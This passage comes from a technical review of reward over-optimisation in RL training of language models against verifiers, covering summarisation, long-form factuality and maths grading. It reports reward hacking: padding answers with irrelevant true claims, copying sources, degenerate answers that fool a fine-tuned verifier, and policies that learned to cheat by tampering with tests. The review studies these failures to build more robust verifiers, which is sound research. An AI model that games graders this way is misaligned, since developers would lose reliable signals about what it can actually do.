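The gains carried over to news at about half the size. Entailment rose by 5.3 points on Reddit and 2.5 on news, and Q² rose by 3.2 and 1.6. Summaries also became shorter, by 4% on Reddit and nearly 7% on news, so the shortening carried over in full. This may be because a model can write less about any text, but has to understand the article to avoid a particular unsupported claim.

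This out-of-domain result is better than that of the verifier-only claim splitters, but the test was also easier. More than 90% of the SFT model's summaries in both datasets already passed the verifier, so reinforcement learning had little to change. The paper reports neither human ratings of the news summaries nor a similar transfer test for the XSum policies, which changed much more.

### Several verifiers with the same preference

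Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, repeated the XSum experiment with *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several verifiers. If one verifier wrongly accepts a summary, the others may reject it. Each ensemble had five entailment models, and in the most diverse ensembles each model had been pretrained separately.

The ensembles helped only slightly. With the ensemble, as with every individual verifier, summaries quickly became shorter and contained a smaller proportion of numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues describe such failures as cases in which all the verifiers make similar errors. A simpler possibility for entailment is that the verifiers were right. A short summary without numbers often is supported by its article, so a more accurate verifier would accept it too.

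Their policy had 770 million parameters, the size at which Roit and colleagues saw little change in length. The run in which numbers disappeared used a KL coefficient of 0.03. Roit and colleagues' strong setting is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.25 once the whole reward is divided by 1 − α. The two reward scales may differ, but this suggests that a moderately large model can still shorten its summaries when the KL penalty is weak.

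The direction of the drift depends on the verifier. Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries of Reddit posts using models trained on human judgements of summary quality, and the summaries became about twice as long and copied longer passages. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, so optimisation greatly amplified a small preference for length.

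### Rewards that count missing information

Adding rewards for other qualities does not necessarily preserve detail. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance together. One method used the lowest of the four scores as the reward. Another removed the part of each score's gradient that conflicted with another score's gradient.

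When the BART model summarised US legislation, these methods cut the average summary from 73 words to 39 and 37. Three experts still rated the shorter summaries higher on every question, with average salience scores rising from 3.81 to 4.36 and 4.55. But they rated summaries of only ten documents, and their definition of salience favoured summaries that contained only the most important information. The relevance reward was defined similarly, so it probably encouraged shortening. Simply adding the four scores together reduced fluency from 0.864 to 0.465 while raising the other three scores.

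Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, measured omission more directly. They extracted key facts from reference summaries and defined *completeness* as the share of these facts that a new summary covered, and *conciseness* as the share of the summary's sentences that matched a key fact. They compared training Llama-3-8B to imitate selected summaries with training it by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

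| Training | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| DPO, faithfulness only | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| DPO, average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitation of the most faithful summary | 90.3 | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Imitation of the best summary on all three | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 |

Preference training for faithfulness alone barely reduced completeness, unlike the repeated loss of numbers on XSum, perhaps because DPO learned from existing summaries and did not keep sampling new, shorter ones to reward. Imitation reduced completeness more, even when the examples were the best available on all three measures, so it does not reliably protect detail either.

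Training on all three measures improved all three, and human raters confirmed the result, with completeness rising from 63.6% to 69.7%. They did not check the faithfulness-only version, whose scores came from an automated judge in the same Llama family as the model that supplied the training feedback. Completeness depends on the reference summary, so a useful detail missing from the reference would not count.

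Other rewards include coverage from the start. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a length reward with an F1 score for topics. The recall part of F1 falls when a summary leaves out a topic, an omission that an entailment reward would not penalise.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that rewarding supported sentences can also encourage copying. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from retrieved passages, and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a verifier classified as supported. GRPO without a KL penalty raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. Answers also shrank from 74 words to 14, a greater loss of detail than in any of the XSum results for the larger models. Adding a KL penalty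 kept copying at its original level and answers at 60 words, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%.

Copying increased much less in the XSum experiment, which always used a KL penalty. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75% under weak regularisation, and the copied passages remained very short.

Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. They also calculated a separate advantage for each sentence, relative to all the sentences sampled for the same question, so a good sentence keeps its credit even if another sentence in the answer is wrong. Across four models and five question sets, the median number of supported, uncopied sentences rose by 46%, and two language-model judges rated the complete answers about as good as those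 of the original models.

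## Long answers rewarded by a fact-checking pipeline

A summariser's verifier can check claims against the source article, but when a model answers questions from memory, the verifier has to look up evidence for each claim. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first posted in August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model at Meta with this kind of reward. Unlike the XSum summaries, the answers did not lose detail. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence supported, the model gave more correct facts than before. But another language model preferred these answers less often, apparently because many of the facts were irrelevant.

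### Precision, detail and relevance

The verifier is the full VeriScore pipeline, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Google Search results. If the evidence supports F of an answer's T claims, the answer's precision is F/T.

A reward based only on precision is easy to exploit, because an answer with one correct fact scores 100%, while an answer with 50 claims, five of them wrong, scores 90%. Also rewarding the number of supported facts still leaves a loophole, because a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The model did something similar in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

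Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · win

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, "win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original, untrained model, which also writes the reference answer. A badly formatted response scores −1.

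Here are three invented answers, scored with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision term | Detail term | Win term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct fact | 1 of 1 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.507 |
| Detailed and on topic | 32 of 40 | 0.780 | 0.035 | 0.1 | 0.915 |
| Padded with general facts | 36 of 40 | 0.878 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.914 |

The added 1 is enough to make the single fact unattractive. The win term roughly cancels a ten-point advantage in precision, so the padded answer would get a higher reward if the advantage were larger.

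### What each term did

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained with SFT on 3,000 questions and then with GRPO on about 4,000 more, with four answers sampled for each question in the GRPO stage. The results below are averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate (%) |
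|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With the precision reward alone, both factual measures improved, and a problem was visible only in the win rate. Adding the detail reward improved precision and detail further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, which shows that an auxiliary reward can make over-optimisation worse. On inspection, Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were correct but less relevant. The relevance reward raised the win rate above 50%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number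 of supported facts by one.

The reward for precision also increased detail. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out a possible reason in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which is that F/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. But this effect is tiny for long answers. At 70% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 adds only about 0.006.

The model has a stronger incentive to pad, because safe statements raise precision itself. After SFT, its answers had roughly 17 supported claims out of 31, or 55%. Adding nine truisms would make that 26 out of 40, or 65%. Removing nine errors would help more, giving 17 out of 22, or 77%, but the model would have to identify which claims were wrong. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it would account for the higher precision, greater detail and lower relevance. It would also explain the contrast with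 XSum, where the verifier gave one score to the whole summary. An extra sentence could make that summary harder to support but could not make up for an existing error.

The size of the detail reward's effect is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported facts adds only about 0.002 to the reward. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not magnify such small differences. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the change may be variation between runs. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the larger weight produced many more facts and a lower win rate.

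On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, the model trained for precision and relevance went from 7.8 supported facts to 20.2, and from 22.2% precision to 54.8%. This was its largest proportional gain in facts and its largest gain in precision, but Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where its win rate fell below 50%, at 47.1%. Padding is a plausible explanation for the added facts when a model has no search tool and knows little about the subject, though some of them may have been knowledge that the original model had left out.

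### Imitation reduced the detail

The SFT stage had already changed how much the model wrote. Chen and colleagues prompted the original model with two handwritten examples of careful reasoning, sampled ten responses to each question, and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts fell from 23.5 to 17.5. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers about as good as the originals, with a win rate of 51.0%.

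Selecting for precision favours short answers partly through chance. Suppose every claim has a 50% chance of being correct. An answer with ten claims has a 17% chance of reaching 70% precision, while one with 40 claims has less than a 1% chance. So the most precise of ten samples will often be a short answer that happened to contain few mistakes.

The prompt and the new reasoning format may also have shortened the answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the most factual of eight of its own answers, and the share of false claims fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. Selection alone may therefore have been a minor factor at Meta, but the two cases are hard to compare because Qwen3-8B already reasoned before answering.

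Amatya and colleagues repeated the Meta SFT stage with the released examples and again found less detail. Supported facts fell from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography and from 19.8 to 17.1 on more general questions. Imitation had the opposite effect on the claim splitter, whose teacher split claims more finely than it did. Imitation seems to pass on the level of detail in the examples, so it preserves detail only if they are detailed enough.

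In the Meta study, Chen and colleagues also tried DPO after SFT, using pairs of answers that differed in precision by more than 10 points and in length by no more than 10%. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported facts, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They contrast this with the 54.4% from reinforcement learning, but the objectives also differed, because relevance played no part in choosing the DPO pairs. Reinforcement learning on precision alone is a closer comparison, and its win rate was 43.5%.

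### Rewarding only error-free answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues removed the incentive to pad answers by making the reward all-or-nothing. Their verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Adding true statements therefore doesn't increase the reward, and a single doubtful one could reduce it to 0.

With this reward, Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. Training on VeriScore precision instead lowered it to 42.2, and the answers contained irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. A third version, which gave a reward of 1 when VeriScore reached 0.5, also harmed helpfulness. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to that reward's sensitivity to style, but padding could also be the cause, since true but irrelevant statements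 can lift an answer over the threshold.

The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for useful detail either, so keeping that detail depends on the KL penalty. In one ablation, a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. Those benchmarks include the ones they use to show that the model kept its abilities, so the stopping rule partly guarantees that result.

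Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter version without a KL penalty. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. Their auxiliary terms were penalties of up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and for sparse answers.

The penalty for sparse answers is small compared with the risk of adding claims. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, the probability that every claim passes is 0.74 for an answer with ten claims and 0.54 for one with twenty. Even the full penalty would only just cancel the ten-claim answer's advantage.

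The effect on detail depended heavily on how accurate the model already was. The rows for Qwen3-4B below multiply the average number of claims by the share that were correct:

| Model and test | Correct claims before | Correct claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biographies, with KL penalty | 8.8 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies, no KL penalty | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
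| Qwen3-4B, LongFact, no KL penalty | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

On biographies, both models mostly dropped false claims. On LongFact, where about 90% of claims were already correct, Qwen3-4B lost about three correct claims for every false claim it removed. The reward is therefore most useful when there are many errors to remove, much like the entailment reward on XSum. These rows come from a version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. When Wang and colleagues checked only the final answer, correct claims per biography fell to 2.7.

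Two other auxiliary rewards were meant to restore detail. One gave credit when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's answer. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the longer original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, which restored length but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. In the Meta study, the win reward also improved relevance without adding facts, so comparison with an earlier answer seems a poor way to protect detail.

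### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A reward can also specify which facts an answer should include. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked their claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important claims that were supported. During training, the policy earned credit for covering these facts and for not contradicting them. A separate truthfulness model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scored every claim in the answer. This method needs no web search during training, and because the checklist comes from the original model's own answers, it doesn't require facts the model never knew.

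The researchers varied the weights of these rewards while training Qwen2.5-14B. All versions also had a length penalty and a small reward for general quality.

| Factual reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.614 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.729 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
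| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.633 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Half truthfulness, half checklist | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.776 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

Recall measures how many supported facts an answer contains, relative to a fixed target. When only truthfulness was rewarded, recall fell sharply on LongWiki. It rose slightly on LongFact, but the win rate there was only 36.8%. A general-quality reward was not enough to prevent this. Combining the two factual rewards worked much better, although the very high win rates are against a weak baseline, a model that had only been pretrained.

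Li and colleagues also have evidence that rewarding more claims can help. They started from a Qwen model trained to imitate a larger DeepSeek model, with a LongFact recall of only 0.403. Rewarding factual precision alone raised recall only to 0.406, with a win rate of 29.6%. When they added a reward for the number of claims, recall rose to 0.652 and the win rate to 70.3%, while precision fell only slightly. The model's answers were short to begin with, which may be why extra claims were more useful here than in the Meta study.

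Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used supervised training instead. They labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable with VeriScore. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer without the unreliable content, and the model learned to produce the labels and the revised answer together. On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. They trained smaller models further on a larger model's predictions for the smaller models' own outputs. Across the Qwen models, the complete method cut answer length by 56–63%.

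Shortening the answers may have removed more facts than the recall score shows. Recall stops rising once an answer reaches the target number of supported facts, so an answer can lose facts above the target without lowering its recall.

Luo and colleagues also retrained Llama-3.1-8B with two of the earlier rewards. The three-part VeriScore reward raised recall from 67.7% to 80.6% but left precision at about 63%, and the all-or-nothing reward had almost the same effect. Neither run reproduced the original studies' large gains in precision. Both runs served as baselines for a competing method and used different training questions, so they do not settle whether the rewards work.

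### How far to trust the scores

Chen and colleagues did not ask people to check their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check claims during training, and VeriScore's own fine-tuned models in the final tests. Using different models reduces the risk that the policy learned one verifier's quirks, but it does not protect against padding, because both versions count every supported claim, relevant or not.

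Amatya and colleagues measured padding directly. In one of their runs, the model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described garden designers in general. The precision term was 0.93. With the full reward, 36% of biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant.

However, such claims were about equally common with every method that wrote long answers. On biographies, they made up 12% of the original model's supported claims and 11% after training with the Meta reward. On the more general questions, their share rose from 20% to 25%. Padding was therefore already common before training, and these runs are only weak evidence that the reward increased it.

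Amatya and colleagues also trained for just 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original work, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the general questions, while the number of supported facts fell. The reward barely changed during training, so the results are weak evidence of what full training would do.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. The model that identified irrelevant claims was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the padding figures above are likely too high.

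The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the original model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The model trained with the Meta reward went from slightly less precise than the original to significantly more precise. A verifier counts a true claim as an error when it finds no support for it, so training against such a verifier can also favour facts that are easy to look up.

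## Mathematics answers graded by a trained verifier

Mathematics questions usually come with a reference answer, so a verifier only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. A fixed rule can often do this, but it also rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Training improved with an off-the-shelf model as the verifier, but it collapsed with a version fine-tuned to be more accurate, because the policy learned degenerate answers that the fine-tuned verifier accepted. The policy's reward rose while its real accuracy fell. Unlike the claim splitter's drift, this was clearly verifier error, and the most effective remedies so far change the verifier.

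### What the rules miss

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based programs on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Nearly every answer the programs accepted was correct. The simplest program, which mainly compares strings, rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, which matches the paper's headline figure for rules. The two programs that can interpret mathematical notation rejected 7–8%. A typical mistake was to reject 45° when the reference answer was π/4. Correct answers were rejected much more often on science questions, where the program later used in training rejected 53% of them.

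Better programming would fix some of the errors in rule-based grading. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that reliability differs by 41 points between widely used programs, mostly because of how they handle spaces. But rules also work poorly on answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which a rule-based program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about such answers. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 158.

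### A second opinion on rejected answers

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained. At each step, they sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions. They used no SFT or KL penalty, so almost nothing kept the policy close to its starting point.

Their hybrid verifier applies the rules first and consults a language model only if the rules reject an answer. The language model can therefore only overturn rejections. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms, but any new mistakes are wrong acceptances. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests that wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections. In a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly, training with a verifier that erred toward acceptance lowered the true reward in every replication run.

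The off-the-shelf model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. They also ran general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that also reasons before giving a verdict.

To track the true reward, they had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 answers (chance-corrected agreement of 0.93). Those were ordinary answers, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which answers without content fooled GPT-4o 14.6% of the time on average. If that happened here, the true reward fell further than measured.

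| Model that rechecks rejected answers | Trained on DeepScaleR, mathematics average | Trained on Skywork-OR1, mathematics average | Trained on science questions, GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None, rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Off-the-shelf | 57.3 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 are sets of mathematics questions, and each mathematics average covers six benchmarks. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward on DeepScaleR rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The two diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

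The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show most of the collapse. On DeepScaleR, training with the fine-tuned verifier even gave slightly higher scores than training with rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, it scored 3.2 points lower and was behind on all six benchmarks.

The gain from the off-the-shelf verifier is less certain. More than a third of the 2.3 points comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, and each setting had only one run. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by up to 10 points, and that training is especially unstable without SFT. The collapse is much better established, because the verifier's scores diverged from GPT-4o's on all three datasets.

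### Why static accuracy was a poor guide

A static test measures a verifier on a fixed set of answers. The next table gives the language model's precision and recall for correct answers, using only answers that the rules had rejected. For the attack test, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of degenerate or manipulative answer and measured how often each verifier accepted them. The table also includes xVerify-3B, a model trained to give a verdict without written reasoning.

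| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Attacks accepted (%) | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4 | No |

Fine-tuning improved both static measures and made the verifier easier to fool. On DeepScaleR answers, however, it raised recall from 0.50 to 0.58 while precision fell from 0.70 to 0.69, so the verifier mostly became more lenient. When combined with the rules, the fine-tuned and original verifiers differed by half a point or less on either measure, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores that one would fail.

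Static tests miss this weakness because their answers come from models that were not trained against the verifier. If one answer in 10,000 is degenerate in a way that the verifier accepts, a test set of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none. Training samples 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million in 450 steps, so GRPO would have roughly 370 chances to reinforce such an answer, even if the policy never learned to produce them more often.

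The policy gains most from switching to degenerate answers on hard questions. If it solves a question 10% of the time and the verifier accepts a degenerate answer 30% of the time, switching triples the expected reward. On a question it solves 60% of the time, switching would halve the expected reward.

Grading errors do much less damage when the policy cannot learn to trigger them, so the error rate alone is not enough to predict the harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a rule wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular keyword.

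Testing verifiers on a fixed benchmark can still rule out the very inaccurate ones. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less on one benchmark made a policy worse than it had been before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. However, such testing does little to show which of the remaining verifiers will stay reliable when a policy is trained against them.

The attack test is a more direct check, but it doesn't explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier and never the off-the-shelf one. The policy learned two types of degenerate answer from the fine-tuned verifier, which accepted them 29.5% and 10.6% of the time in the test. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted the same two types 23.6% and 20.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf verifier, but the same policy exploited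 the fine-tuned one.

The outcome may have been due to chance. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which training against one judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. If training against the off-the-shelf verifier collapsed equally often, a single run would still look safe half the time.

### Verifiers that give a direct verdict

The run with xVerify-3B is the best evidence that a more robust verifier can prevent exploitation. Over 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's judgements, and the gap did not grow. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7, compared with 20.4 for the best checkpoint from the run with the off-the-shelf verifier. That lead is less than half a problem, and the paper reports no other benchmark scores for the xVerify-3B run.

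Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that reasons in writing can be steered by the answer it is grading, while one that outputs only a verdict has no intermediate text to corrupt. They also suggest that training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. A version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1% of the attacks, so size does not explain the resistance.

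ByteDance's developers, in contrast, replaced a verifier that answers yes or no with one that reasons first, and state that the reasoning makes exploitation harder. Their evidence is accuracy on a fixed set of 456 difficult cases, where the reasoning verifier scored 99.3% and the direct one 82.7%. They had selected those cases because the direct verifier handled them inconsistently, and they report no measurement of exploitation during training.

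Both views may be right, but about different models. In Huang and colleagues' attack test, reasoning verifiers with 14 and 32 billion parameters accepted only 1.6% and 1.8% of attacks, so the weakness is most serious in small models. Large models can still be vulnerable, since a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 12%.

A verifier that gives a direct verdict can also be over-optimised. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier to score a response without reasoning, given the question and the reference answer. It was 89.4% accurate on a mathematics test, compared with 82.2% for xVerify-3B. When it supplied the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the reward rose close to its maximum and the policy collapsed. The paper reports that the policy's average score fell from 54.9 before training to 38.9, although the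 five benchmark scores it lists average only 29.2. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse.

Hong and colleagues used their classifier to grade every answer, whereas xVerify graded only the answers that the rules had rejected. In this hybrid setup, correct answers in a standard form earn full reward without depending on xVerify, which makes solving the problem more rewarding relative to fooling the verifier. The two experiments also used different policies and training data, so comparing them does not show what made xVerify safer.

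### Updating the verifier during training

Hong and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the verifier alongside the policy. For each question, they took one of the policy's solutions that the rules accepted, which is almost always correct. An assistant model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the rules confirmed the error. The verifier then learned to score the original above the rewrite.

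With this change, the Qwen policy averaged 58.0, compared with 57.5 for rules alone, and a Llama policy averaged 42.7, compared with 42.2. The reward stayed near 0.5 instead of approaching 1. The verifier's static accuracy stayed near 89.7%, so two verifiers with almost the same accuracy produced opposite results.

It is unclear why this works, because the wrong examples were altered versions of correct solutions, not the answers that had fooled the fixed verifier. Perhaps frequent updates change which wrong answers the verifier accepts before the policy learns to exploit them. The method also depends on reliable rules for choosing examples, and it beat using those rules as the reward by only half a point.

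Li, Wu and Liu repaired their judge more directly, by fine-tuning it on inputs that had fooled it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all eight collapses, across two datasets, that had happened because judges accepted answers they should have rejected. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Regularising the policy instead

Huang and colleagues used neither SFT nor a KL penalty in their xVerify run, so it suggests that a robust verifier may make it unnecessary to regularise the policy, at least for several hundred steps. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the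 judge.

Besides the KL penalty, they tested *gradient regularisation*, which maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that small changes to the model change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks of this kind, where the judge's score is also least accurate. Their theory does not exclude broad regions in which the judge is wrong, and there the method could make exploitation worse.

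| Regularisation | Language-model judge, accuracy (%) | Rule, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8 | 75.7 |

These results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which scored 37.5% before training. When trained against the weak judge, the policy collapsed without regularisation but improved greatly with it. Even so, it did better with the rule and no regularisation than with the judge and either regulariser. Adding a KL penalty to training with the rule made almost no difference.

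Some tasks have no rules for checking answers, so developers can't replace a learned verifier with a rule-based one, and a KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation. Outside mathematics, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that KL penalties of four strengths all failed to stop a policy from exploiting a judge that did not reason.

Huang and colleagues did not test imitation as a remedy. Starting with imitation could make degenerate answers rarer, but with millions of samples, even a tenfold reduction would leave dozens for the policy to learn from. Imitation can also introduce an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six policies first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the test. Two of the policies began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and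 their true reward collapsed. Filtering the examples by true reward removed the inherited cheating.

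## Adding an imitation loss to the training objective

An imitation loss, unlike a warm start, stays active during reinforcement learning, so each update both raises the verifier's score and makes a set of example outputs more likely. In principle, this keeps those outputs probable much more effectively than a KL penalty does. A 2024 theorem supports the idea for models that learn from a fixed set of human preferences, but it doesn't cover online training against a fixed verifier. In the most direct test, an imitation loss with a constant weight did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Varying the weight worked better, as did replacing the loss with a model that learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs.

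### InstructGPT's pretraining term

OpenAI added a loss of this kind when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings and optimised the policy against it with PPO, using a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. The policy's scores on several public benchmarks fell. To reverse this, they mixed GPT-3's pretraining text into the updates and maximised

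average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · average of log π(z)

Here r is the reward model's score, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ is the weight of the new term. The term has the same form as the SFT loss, but it trains the model to imitate ordinary internet text instead of good answers.

Ouyang and colleagues varied γ, the weight on the pretraining term, and found a value that reversed the declines on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2, with little reduction in reward. A stronger KL penalty reduced reward much more and never fully restored either score. Measuring the penalty against GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. In the main comparison, the pretraining term made the declines smaller on every benchmark, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2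 and translation.

Adding the imitation loss made little difference to how often contractors preferred the model's answers. It preserved abilities that the reward did not measure, but there is no sign that it reduced over-optimisation of the reward model.

Moonshot AI added a similar loss term when training its 2025 model, Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, the developers combined checkable rewards with the judgements of a critic model, which they kept updating on tasks with checkable answers. The added loss trained the model to imitate hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of raw pretraining text, again to prevent forgetting.

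### How it differs from a KL penalty

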